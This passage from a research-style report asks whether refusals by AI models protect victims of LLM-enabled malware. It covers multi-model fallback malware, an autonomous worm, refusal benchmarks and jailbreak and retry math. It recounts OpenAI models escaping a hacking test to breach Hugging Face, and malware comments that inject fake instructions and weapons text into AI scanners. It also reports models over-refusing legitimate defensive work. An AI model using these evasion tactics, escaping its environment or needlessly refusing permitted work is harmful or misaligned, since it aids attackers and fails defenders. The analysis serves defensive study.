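As Tom's Hardware notes, Volta can also skip the AI step. If every model refused, the attacker would still have everything the program had stolen, but unsorted. That would inconvenience a criminal with thousands of victims who wants to know whose accounts to empty first, and it might give the victims a little more time to change their passwords. It is unclear whether Volta has any victims. Dutta (2026), in *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions*, cites WIRED as reporting that Talos did not track its use in real attacks.

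Oesch and colleagues argue that falling back on prewritten code puts attackers at a disadvantage, because antivirus software can recognise it. Researchers disagree about how large that disadvantage is. SentinelOne stresses that traditional signatures, which match known pieces of code, fail against code that a model writes during the attack. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found in its August 2026 study that existing tools caught AI-enabled malware in the same way as any other malware. It concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

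Both can be right, since signature scanning checks a program's code and behavioural monitoring checks what the program does. An attacker who gives up the model loses more on a computer with only signature scanning than on one with behavioural monitoring. Palo Alto Networks sells behavioural monitoring, and almost all of its samples came from test machines and VirusTotal, so its finding is weak evidence about malware that real attackers have carefully hidden.

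Ordinary code is better than a language model for some jobs. The smaller model in the NYU ransomware experiment usually got the encryption slightly wrong, whereas tested code does this reliably. Ordinary code is a poor substitute when the job requires understanding documents. A program can search for the word "password", but it can't easily identify which of 10,000 letters would embarrass their author.

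### Calling a hosted model

Volta tries a Claude model from Anthropic first. If that model refuses, it tries one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and then one from Google. Fetterman infers that Volta's author expected refusals and chose more permissive models as fallbacks. The author presumably put Claude first because its answers were better, so a refusal may still leave the attacker with worse answers.

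Switching makes a strong refusal by any one model much less useful. If the three models refuse with probabilities *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, then

P(all refuse) ≤ min(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃).

An attacker who tries several models can be refused by all of them no more often than the most compliant one refuses. If three models refused 90%, 50% and 20% of requests (invented figures), all three would refuse the same request at most 20% of the time. If the refusals were independent, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. The true figure would probably lie between 9% and 20%, because a request that one model refuses is more likely to be refused by the others.

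Volta reaches all three models through one intermediary service. If that service blocked the attacker's access, Volta would lose all three at once, and switching between them wouldn't help.

CLOSEDQUORUM, the program in which up to four hosted models vote, depends less on any one model. According to Fetterman, it reduces each decision to a choice from a limited set of actions. It is designed to steal login details and cryptocurrency wallets without a human operator or a server of the attacker's own. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can keep operating without one of its services. A refusal would presumably have the same effect as an outage, removing one vote and leaving the other models to decide. A request to pick from a list may also look less alarming than a request for malicious code.

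CLOSEDQUORUM depends on models far more than Volta does. If all four of its models refused, or all four providers cancelled the attacker's keys, it would have no way to choose its next action. Each extra provider is also one more company that might notice the abuse. These conclusions come from an analysis of the code, since Talos never saw a complete run. The program is probably more than a research exercise, because Talos connected its developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud.

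The best-established case is APT28's PROMPTSTEAL. Decipher's *Google* (2025) quotes Google's researchers as calling it their "first observation of malware querying a LLM deployed in live operations". The malware posed as an image generator, which may also have made its contact with an AI service look normal.

Attackers who use hosted models still have to choose between a more capable model and one that complies more readily. Fishbein scored five ways of gaining access to models on several measures, each from 0 to 5. Three scored 4 or 5 for capability but only 1 or 2 for compliance. The other two, models sold to criminals and strangers' unprotected servers, scored 5 for compliance but 3 for capability. These scores are one analyst's judgement, but they suggest that refusals by the best hosted models push attackers towards weaker ones.

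Fishbein considers the unprotected servers the most durable source. They have no key to cancel, and their owners usually don't know that anyone else is using them. An attacker with a list of such servers can largely avoid both refusals and account closures, though the requests still have to leave the victim's network.

### Installing a model on a captured machine

An attacker can avoid model providers by running an open-weight model on a computer they have broken into. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm that does this. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and this one uses the model to work out a separate attack for each computer. Older worms such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right updates stopped them.

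The worm brings its own model, so it doesn't matter whether the victim has one or how firmly that model refuses. The worm is designed to install a copy of its model on any machine it captures that has a suitable graphics processor. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their requests to that model. An intruder could use the same arrangement in an office where most computers have a strict model or none, because one permissive model on a powerful machine could serve them all.

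Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 computers and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper also gives the middle figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher percentage is the share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.)

Individual attacks were unreliable. Of 954 attempts across all the runs, 785 identified the right weakness, 346 went on to gain administrator access and 306 ended with a working copy of the worm. The worm succeeded because other copies could try again wherever one had failed. The most common problem was faulty attack code. The main breakdown of failures has no category for refusals, although Guan and colleagues used a publicly available model from 2025 without altering it. Any refusals that ended an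 attempt would have to be among the few failures listed as "other".

From this, Guan and colleagues conclude that "centralized safety controls, such as service refusals or rate limiting, are structurally irrelevant" to such a worm. That is correct about providers, who can't refuse requests they never receive. It doesn't show that trained refusals in open-weight models are irrelevant, since the worm's own model could in principle have refused. But the attacker chooses that model and can test it beforehand, which removes the uncertainty that the Oak Ridge argument relies on.

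The test network was also much easier to attack than a real one. Every computer had at least one vulnerability that the researchers had planted, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and every computer could reach every other. The results therefore don't predict how far the worm would spread through a company that installs updates and monitors its machines.

The worm is also limited by its need for a powerful machine. The model ran on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a type found in data centres and research clusters but not in ordinary office computers. In the main runs, all copies of the worm shared a pool of these processors, which let Guan and colleagues simulate several networks at once. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. A real worm that began with a single suitable machine might therefore spread more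 slowly than the worm in the main runs.

Even with the shared pool, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target needed hundreds of requests to the model. Defenders would have far more time to respond than they had with WannaCry, though faster hardware will shorten that time.

The study's results conflict with those of OpenAI's more reassuring tests of gpt-oss, in which no model succeeded on simulated networks without hints. Guan and colleagues blame the software around the models in such tests, and argue that a program which gives a small model the right information at the right moment can make up for much of the knowledge the model lacks. As evidence, their worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on computers with vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training, using published information about those vulnerabilities. But the two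 studies used different networks as well as different software, so they don't show how much each mattered.

There is little evidence that criminals already install models this way. Fishbein found 14 model servers on the open internet that showed signs of a break-in and had a small public model loaded on them. The intruder seems to have loaded the model only to confirm that the break-in had worked.

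### Carrying a small model

Malware that contained its own model could avoid using the network or searching for a powerful machine, but in October 2026 Hortea and colleagues still found such models too demanding for widespread use.

Unit 42, which studies real attacks, reported much the same in a 2026 article on how malware uses AI. It wrote that attackers had "significant challenges" both installing local models on a target and building them into malware. It knew of no attack in the wild that a local model had directed.

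### How much do the alternatives expose the attacker?

Defenders of refusals can reply that every alternative leaves traces that a request to the victim's own model would not. Hosted models need keys, which are easy to find. SentinelOne searched a year of files on VirusTotal and found more than 6,000 different keys in over 7,000 samples. Most of the samples were harmless programs whose developers had been careless, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, but the search also led to malware. Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal and cancel any keys they find, which would explain why almost all the keys in Fishbein's own collection no longer worked.

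These searches may also overstate how popular hosted models are among attackers. Malware that uses the victim's own model needs no API key, so a search for keys will miss it. SentinelOne also searched for embedded prompts, which should catch some of this malware.

Network traffic reveals an attacker only if someone is monitoring it. A connection to an AI service is a clear warning in an organisation that blocks such services, but it is easy to overlook where staff use chatbots all day.

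A large download is harder to hide. At 100 megabits per second, the smaller NYU model (about 14 gigabytes) would take around 19 minutes to download, and the larger one (65 gigabytes) almost an hour and a half. Running either would also put a noticeable load on most computers. The worm in the Toronto study left consistent traces too, including reused passwords and unusual connections between machines. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that a criminal could direct the same model to conceal such traces.

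The strength of this reply therefore depends on the organisation. Providers cancel keys whether or not the victim is monitoring its systems, but downloads, traffic and processor load expose an attacker only if someone monitors them. On an unmonitored computer with an open internet connection, the attacker can easily use an alternative, so a refusal by the local model hinders the attack only slightly.

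### When is the victim's own model still the best choice?

Nobody appears to have measured which attackers prefer to use a victim's model, so we have to infer it from the model's advantages and drawbacks, which suit some attackers much better than others. Using the model leaves few traces outside the infected machine but, as Fishbein points out, the machine's hardware limits what the model can do.

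A criminal who infects as many computers as possible has little reason to use a model on the victim's machine. The malware must work on every machine, most machines have no suitable model, and getting caught on a few of them matters little. Volta's design, in which ordinary code steals everything and a hosted model then sorts it, makes more sense for this attacker. This could change if built-in models such as Gemini Nano became common enough to rely on.

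A spy who hopes to remain inside one organisation for months may prefer the local model that staff already use, because requests to it may go unnoticed, while an unexpected download or a new connection to an AI service could end the operation. The spy may also need to pick a few valuable documents out of many thousands. The local model can read them where they are, whereas copying them all out to a hosted model could attract attention.

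The case for refusals is strongest on computers with little or no internet access. Some organisations run local models because their data must stay on site, and malware on such a network may be unable to call a hosted model or download another one. It may also have difficulty sending stolen files out, but it could still carry out sabotage without a connection. The Oak Ridge demonstration program, which deleted training data, could have done so on an isolated machine.

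These attackers will often want the model to read and sort files, which is ordinary work that models rarely refuse. Models are more likely to refuse requests for openly malicious code, but an attacker who plans carefully enough to enter an isolated network can usually write that code in advance. Refusals are most likely to stop an attack when the attacker can't know beforehand what code the target will require, has no connection for downloading it, and can't make the task sound innocent.

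## How are refusals tested, and how much protection does a refusal rate buy?

Under the Oak Ridge argument, a computer with a strongly aligned model ranks above one with a weakly aligned model, so an organisation that accepts the argument needs a way to tell the two apart. Researchers usually send a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test requests, and report the share it refuses, called the refusal rate.

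To test a model's refusals well against malware on a victim's computer, testers would use the model in the form people actually install. They would send it the kinds of request that malware sends, worded to get past that particular model, and try each one several times. They would also check whether the answers worked. Published benchmarks each do some of this.

### What the requests ask for

Collections of "malicious code" requests often mix requests for a program with requests for knowledge. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, classified 6,675 requests from eight collections by a vote of five language models. About 71% were for a program and 29% for knowledge.

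Malware needs code it can run, so refusing to write code should count for more than refusing to share knowledge. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review by the same researchers, mentions their unpublished tests of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all the requests for knowledge, but their refusal rates for matching requests for code were between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points lower. A model could therefore score well on a test that mixes the two kinds of request and still write malware.

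Refusal rates also depend on the form of the request. In the 2024 tests with RMCBench, models refused 40.36% of requests in ordinary language but only 11.52% of those that supplied existing code to work on.

Most test sets consist of openly malicious requests, because testers need to know which answer is correct. Scores on these sets provide little evidence about how models handle dual-use tasks such as file searches.

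### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Testers have thousands of answers to score, so they usually give the job to another language model, known as the judge. The choice of judge can change the measured refusal rate substantially. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, which introduced the MalwareBench benchmark in 2025, compared three judges on the same answers from 29 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o counted 45% of the answers as refusals, GPT-4o mini 63%, and Llama 3.3 70B 41%.

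The judges' results differed most visibly for very small models. For a coding model with 350 million parameters, their figures were 43%, 81% and 40%. That model often produced text unrelated to the request, and the judges probably differed in whether they classified this as a refusal. Three human experts also scored 300 answers. GPT-4o, the best of the judges, matched the experts' scores exactly only 68% of the time.

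None of the thirteen benchmarks in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* came with a standard statistic for how closely raters agree on what counts as a refusal, so a gap of a few points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

Yes-or-no scoring also misses partial help. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) ran 3,312 tests with disguised requests on three hosted models from 2025. The attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time under yes-or-no scoring, but a weighted score that gave credit for partly harmful answers was 52.7%. The higher figure is more relevant when a person reads the answer and can fill in the gaps. Malware running unattended has more trouble using a partial answer, so the yes-or-no score may be more accurate for LLM-enabled malware.

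### Whether the code works

An answer can be useless to the attacker without being a refusal. The MalwareBench judges scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete, well-developed code, but they read the code without running it. JAWS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for coding agents, separately checks whether the agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, whether the code was valid and whether it ran. When given only a written request, agents accepted 61% of the attacks, but just 27% ran from start to finish.

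A benchmark that measured only refusals would have counted more than twice as many successes. Even the 27% figure doesn't measure harm, because a program can run perfectly and still find no data worth stealing.

### Plain, disguised and split requests

For MalwareBench, experts wrote 320 requests for malicious code with six kinds of goal, such as stealing information or destroying a system. The researchers first sent these requests as written, then disguised each one with eleven jailbreak methods, which made 3,520 more.

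Models refused 61% of the plain requests on average, but this figure covers only 12 of the 29 models. The paper's summary gives a refusal rate of 39.92% for disguised requests, while its detailed results give 49.65% across all 29 models. For the 12 models with results for both kinds of request, the average falls from 61% for plain requests to about 53% for disguised ones. This is a much smaller drop than the summary suggests, although the two averages may come from different judges.

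The goal of the request made a larger difference. On average, models refused 71% of requests for tools that take a service offline, but only 38% of requests for code that steals information, which is what most of the malware in this debate does.

MOCHA, another 2025 benchmark, spreads a malicious goal over several messages. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, the open-weight models in the study rejected between 2.5% and 49.0% of requests on average, and the multi-message attacks opened a gap of up to 54.1 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, was the worst affected. The weakness is partly due to training, because further training on MOCHA's examples raised rejection rates on other tests by up to 32.4% without lowering ordinary coding scores.

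### Older results for local models

The worst results for local models come from tests in August 2024. Çetin, Birinci and colleagues, in *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, asked six models for phishing material and for keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. They gave each model eleven keylogger requests, some blunt and some with an innocent cover story, and repeated each request ten times. The two local models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, complied almost every time.

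This is good evidence about those two models and that one kind of program, but it doesn't show that local models in general comply. In MalwareBench, which covers many more kinds of malware, the smaller Llama 3 8B refused 54% of plain requests, and Code Llama 70B refused 90%.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported on three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Newer models have since replaced those in the evaluation.

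### Current open-weight models

More recent tests show that an open-weight model can refuse openly malicious requests quite firmly and still help with an attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as an organisation self-hosting the model might.

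CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make answers less detailed, so an attacker who used it to get past a refusal might have gained little.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. The sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about 6% of the time. But other evaluations had similar results.

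*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code, but a few repeat attempts were enough to overcome these refusals.

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as a forthcoming open-weight release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. Models' lack of ability therefore protects victims less than it did when OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025.

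Leading hosted models respond very differently to security requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 stages of security work, from analysing a flaw to exploiting it. Five of the seven hosted models refused every request for an exploit or proof of concept, including 157 lower-risk ones. Such strictness also hinders defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests from a defensive competition.

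The Next Web's headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* fits the exploit tasks well, but it fits the openly malicious requests less well because GLM-5.2 refused most of them.

These results don't cover the models that malware is likely to find on an office computer. CAISI needed data-centre graphics processors to run GLM-5.2. No public body appears to have published comparable figures for Gemini Nano, Microsoft's Phi models or the small models that people download through Ollama.

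### A worked example

Suppose an organisation does have a reliable refusal rate for its model. To see what the rate is worth, let *r* be the probability that the model refuses a harmful request, and let *n* be the number of such requests an attack needs. If each refusal is independent of the others, the attack gets through without meeting one with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Refusal rate | Attack needs one answer | Attack needs five answers |
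|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.25 | 75% | 24% |
| *r* = 0.9 | 10% | 0.001% |

On these figures, even a weak model stops three-quarters of the attacks that need five answers, and a strong one lets through one in 100,000. This is the best case for refusals, because it assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each step, that refusals are independent of each other and that any refusal ends the attack.

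### Retries

A program can ask again. If it makes up to *k* attempts at each step, the step fails only when the model refuses all *k* times, which happens with probability *r*ᵏ. The attack then succeeds with probability (1 − *r*ᵏ)ⁿ. For an attack that needs five answers:

| Attempts allowed at each step | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.15% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 12% |
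| 50 | Almost 100% | 97% |

After three attempts, the weaker model's refusals provide almost no protection. The stronger model's refusals take more attempts to get past, but fifty attempts at each of five steps is at most 250 requests, all run on the victim's computer.

Benchmarks rarely test repeated attempts. *CyberDualEval* recorded one answer for each stage. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, put questions about terrorism to 27 models. It also asked each question once, and calls this "close to the easiest examination a model could be subjected to".

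Retries can expose the attacker. With *r* = 0.9, a program that keeps asking until it has all five answers will be refused 45 times on average. Nobody sees these refusals on an unmonitored computer, but they would stand out in a log.

### Correlated refusals

Real refusals are not independent of each other, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A model that refuses a request because of its content will probably refuse it again. In the extreme case, the model gives the same response every time, and the first row of the table applies however many times the program retries.

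Correlation between steps favours the attacker. Suppose the model completes all five steps if it accepts the attacker's cover story and refuses them all otherwise. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − *r*, however many steps it has. For the stronger model that is 10%, compared with 0.001% if refusals were independent.

In the NYU ransomware experiment, retrying got past the larger model's refusals to write a ransom note, but usually not its refusals to read private files. A single refusal rate for that model would not distinguish refusals that delay the attacker by seconds from those that persist.

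### Fallbacks

The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs the model for every step. Let *f* be the chance that the attacker has some other way to do what the model refused, such as ordinary code or another model. The probability of success, with one attempt at each step, becomes

(1 − *r*(1 − *f*))ⁿ.

With *f* = 0.8 and five steps, the attack succeeds 77% of the time against the weaker model and 37% of the time against the stronger one. Without a fallback, the figures are 24% and 0.001%. With the fallback, moving from the weaker model to the stronger one roughly halves the attacker's chance of success instead of almost eliminating it.

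If *f* is 1, the refusal rate makes no difference. *f* was close to 1 for the steps that models refused most in the Nx attack and the NYU experiment. An organisation can measure *r* by testing its model, but *f* depends on the attacker's skill and on what else the computer allows, such as internet access.

### Attackers who adapt

An average refusal rate weights every jailbreak wording equally, as if the attacker picked one at random. An attacker who knows which model the malware will find, and can test a copy, will choose the wording that works best. The MalwareBench results for open-weight models show how much that choice matters.

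| Model | Refused plain requests | Refused disguised requests, average of eleven methods | Refused disguised requests, least-refused method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 70B | 90% | 77% | 58% |
| Code Llama 7B | 54% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 53% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 34% | 8% |
| Mistral Large | 32% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 40% | 20% |

On average, jailbreaks did not change how often Llama 3 8B refused and made Llama 3.3 70B refuse more often, because some of the methods backfired. Llama 3.3 refused 97% of requests that used one of these methods, probably because they looked more suspicious than the plain requests. A real attacker would drop a method like that.

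An attack that needs five answers from Llama 3 8B succeeds about 2% of the time at the model's average refusal rate of 53%, and about 35% of the time at its lowest rate of 19%.

The last column overstates the danger in one respect, because the least-refused method doesn't always produce the best code. With Llama 3 8B, that method averaged 1.81 out of 4, while a method the model refused slightly more often averaged 2.75. The column also understates the danger, because an attacker isn't limited to the eleven published methods.

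CAISI reports the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, which is better than averaging, but the list is still fixed. In its prompt injection tests, CAISI also used an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It resisted the tailored ones for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the US hosted models. A malware benchmark could use the same kind of search and report how many attempts it took to get a usable answer, which would be more useful to a defender than a percentage.

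### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested the Oak Ridge claim's prediction that the same malware does less harm on a computer whose model refuses more firmly. The NYU team ran complete attacks, but with only two models. Fleshman and Lucas tested only Gemini Nano. Benchmarks cover dozens of models but assess only their answers.

The full experiment would start with the models people have: Gemini Nano as Chrome installs it, the models built into Windows and Apple devices, and the most popular downloads in their default settings. Small differences in how a model is installed could change the result. CAISI, for example, tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users, and warns that tests through a provider's service might give different results.

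Each model would run on an identical simulated computer, isolated from any real network and containing planted passwords and documents. The researchers would then release the same set of malware on all of them. Some programs would need the model to write new code, while others would only need it to sort files. Each program would have a fixed number of retries and, in half of the runs, a fallback for refused steps. Only one of two groups of attackers would know in advance which model the computer had. Comparing the groups would show how much protection comes from attackers not knowing the model.

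The outcome would be the harm done, for instance the number of working passwords stolen or files lost before the attack ended. To isolate the effect of refusals, the researchers could repeat each run and replace every refusal with an answer from an uncensored version of the same model. This is better than running the whole attack on the uncensored version, which may differ in its other abilities. If *H* is the harm with refusals in place and *H*₀ the harm without them, the protection they provide is

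1 − *H*/*H*₀.

A model that refuses 90% of requests might have a protection score near zero because the malware has other ways to do the refused steps, while one that refuses only 20% might score far higher because it refuses the one step the attack cannot do without. The experiment should also include a large set of ordinary requests from the computer's owner, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the best score.

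## What do stricter refusals cost defenders?

A model that refused every request related to hacking would stop some malware, but it would also refuse to help defenders. An analyst examines a suspicious file to learn how it hides and what it steals. A tester runs an exploit to check that a patch has worked, and an administrator searches the company's own files for exposed passwords. These tasks are dual-use, meaning that attackers ask for help with them too. A false refusal occurs when a model declines a legitimate request like these.

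### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study from the AI company Scale AI, used requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but rates differed widely between models and even more between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the three that anyone can download, 6.6%.

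| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (changing its settings to make it harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers make the same claim. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that drop may have come from asking again.

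These rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, such as apologies and warnings about misuse. In a sample of 200 answers, this method classed 50% as refusals, while human judges classed 35% as refusals. All three models also date from 2024, and *CyberDualEval* found that some newer hosted models are much stricter about exploits.

The chance of a false refusal grows with each task an AI agent handles in an incident. At the rates in the table, and if refusals were independent, an agent that had to investigate a break-in, analyse the malware and harden the computer would complete all three tasks without a refusal only about 30% of the time. *Defensive Refusal Bias* argues that false refusals affect agents more than people because agents cannot rephrase a request or try again. But the NYU ransomware prototype repeated refused requests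 automatically, and a defender's agent could do the same.

With local models, refusals may not be the main obstacle for defenders. In David and Gervais's tests, the standard Gemma 4 31B model failed nearly every task without refusing any. Telling it that the work was authorised made no difference on a subset of ten tasks, where it failed all 50 runs. In one run, it read the right file but identified the wrong function as faulty. A security team that switched to an uncensored model because of such failures might not fix them, and might introduce a new risk. The uncensored version of a smaller Gemma model attempted something unsafe, such as leaving its test environment, in 5.3% of runs.

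### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known false refusals happened during an attack in July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the system consisted of OpenAI models that had escaped from a hacking test for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. Hugging Face wanted language models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

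According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work usually takes.

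Cisco Talos presents this as a warning to other defenders and says that switching to an "unconstrained" model delayed the response. Hugging Face does not say how long the delay was. "Unconstrained" is misleading, because the model, GLM-5.2, refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, although it accepted all ten exploit tasks. Hugging Face needed a model that would do dual-use work, but it did not need one that never refuses.

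Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. Some analysts have to use local models, because using a hosted one sends the provider information about the file under analysis, which may break confidentiality rules set by an employer or client.

Running a model locally keeps the analysis private, but it can be slower and less reliable. In a test with models from 2025, Cisco Talos gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a local model, Devstral 24B, the same three tasks on a small piece of known malware. Claude took 33 minutes and cost about $17. The local model, running on a good desktop computer, had no usage fee but took 87 minutes, wrote less detailed notes and sometimes stopped halfway because it had lost track of its instructions. Its names for the program's functions were still close to those that human analysts had chosen.

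### Malware with text about weapons

In June 2026, attackers appeared to be trying to provoke refusals from AI models. Socket, a company that checks software packages for malware, had found malicious packages on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The packages were part of Hades, a campaign that steals developers' passwords and keys. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that the main file began with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code. The comment contained fake instructions to an AI model and material likely to trigger its safety rules. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes this material as text about nuclear and biological weapons.

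The weapons text was apparently meant to stop a scanner that feeds the start of each file to a language model. If the model refused because of that text, it might never analyse the malicious code below.

There is no public evidence that the trick worked on any particular scanner, and Socket doesn't name one that was fooled. Socket warns that the comment could cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines", but adds that ordinary detection methods still work and that the comment is "not a magical bypass". *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) goes further and states that scanners skip the malicious code.

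At least one scanner may have detected malware despite such a comment. According to Plushcap's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*, a summary of an earlier Socket report, Socket's AI system identified the first wave of Hades packages. Socket says the later packages reused the same family of malware, so the first wave may well have contained a similar comment.

Other attackers have adopted the idea. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. This shows that the group expected an AI scanner, but ESET does not report that the comment defeated one.

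The nearest thing to a success rate comes from *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which covers 84 samples of malware containing text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, though that figure isn't specific to weapons text. Adding a comment takes the attacker almost no effort, so even a modest success rate makes it worthwhile.

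Looser rules about hacking would not solve this problem, because the text is about weapons. An uncensored model probably wouldn't refuse, but a different comment could still mislead it. The earliest sample in Fetterman's collection, from January 2025, had a comment describing it as a harmless program that generates prime numbers, and Fetterman found the same comment in nine other scripts.

A better remedy, which Fetterman recommends, is to design the scanner to treat text inside a file as evidence, never as an instruction. The comment must be in plain text for the model to read it, so a simple search can find it too. A scanner could also treat any refusal as suspicious, since few legitimate programs begin with a request for a nuclear weapon.

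### From refusals to uncensored models

Security teams that keep getting refusals have a good reason to install a model that doesn't refuse. If they put it on their everyday computers, which the Oak Ridge researchers advise against, malware that gets in may find it there.

Cisco Talos proposes, among other workarounds, a gateway that detects when a hosted model has refused a request and automatically sends the request to a smaller, unconstrained model that the organisation controls. This would save analysts time, but it could also make things easier still for an intruder, because any malware able to use the gateway would get the same fallback. The Volta infostealer's developer had to write a list of fallback models into the program, whereas here the victim would already have set one up.

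Talos also suggests renting servers to run a model of the organisation's choice, or sharing one among companies in the same industry. Either arrangement would keep the model's files off analysts' computers, though an intruder might still be able to send it requests through an analyst's account.

### Three ways to reduce false refusals

| Approach | How it helps defenders | Does it work for a model that anyone can download? |
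|---|---|---|
| Access for verified professionals | The provider checks who the users are and blocks less of their work | No, because no provider stands between the user and the model |
| A model specialised for security work | The developer trains it to accept and perform defensive tasks | Partly, because attackers can download it too |
| A separate machine | The organisation limits who can reach a permissive model | Yes, whichever model it is |

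OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme in which the company's classifiers refuse approved defenders less often. OpenAI also offers a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI now lets vetted security companies build this kind of access into their products, which could help customers too small to apply for themselves.

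*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* lists reviewing code for security, patching known flaws and sorting alerts among the tasks open to everyone, but says that Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing. Professionals can apply to have less of this work blocked.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused help with permitted work, and their data still goes to the provider. An organisation that applies for approval during an attack may also get its answer too late. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the Hugging Face breach, makes this point for SANS and writes that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

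Verified access could also help an intruder. On Anthropic's team plans, it applies to every user in the team. Malware that took over any member's session, as the Nx malware did with its victims' AI tools, might therefore face fewer blocks.

None of this works for a downloaded model, because there is no user account to check. If a developer trained the model to trust people who claim to be professionals, attackers could make the same claim. A developer could give a specialised model only to approved organisations, but then it would no longer be open-weight, and the restriction would fail if any of them leaked it.

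Separate machines avoid the problem because they don't depend on the model to identify the user. They also suit malware analysis, which already requires isolation. Talos notes that the model can run on a server with a powerful graphics processor while the malware stays on a more restricted machine. The server needs its own access controls, or malware on any office computer could use it.

### Is the friction worth it?

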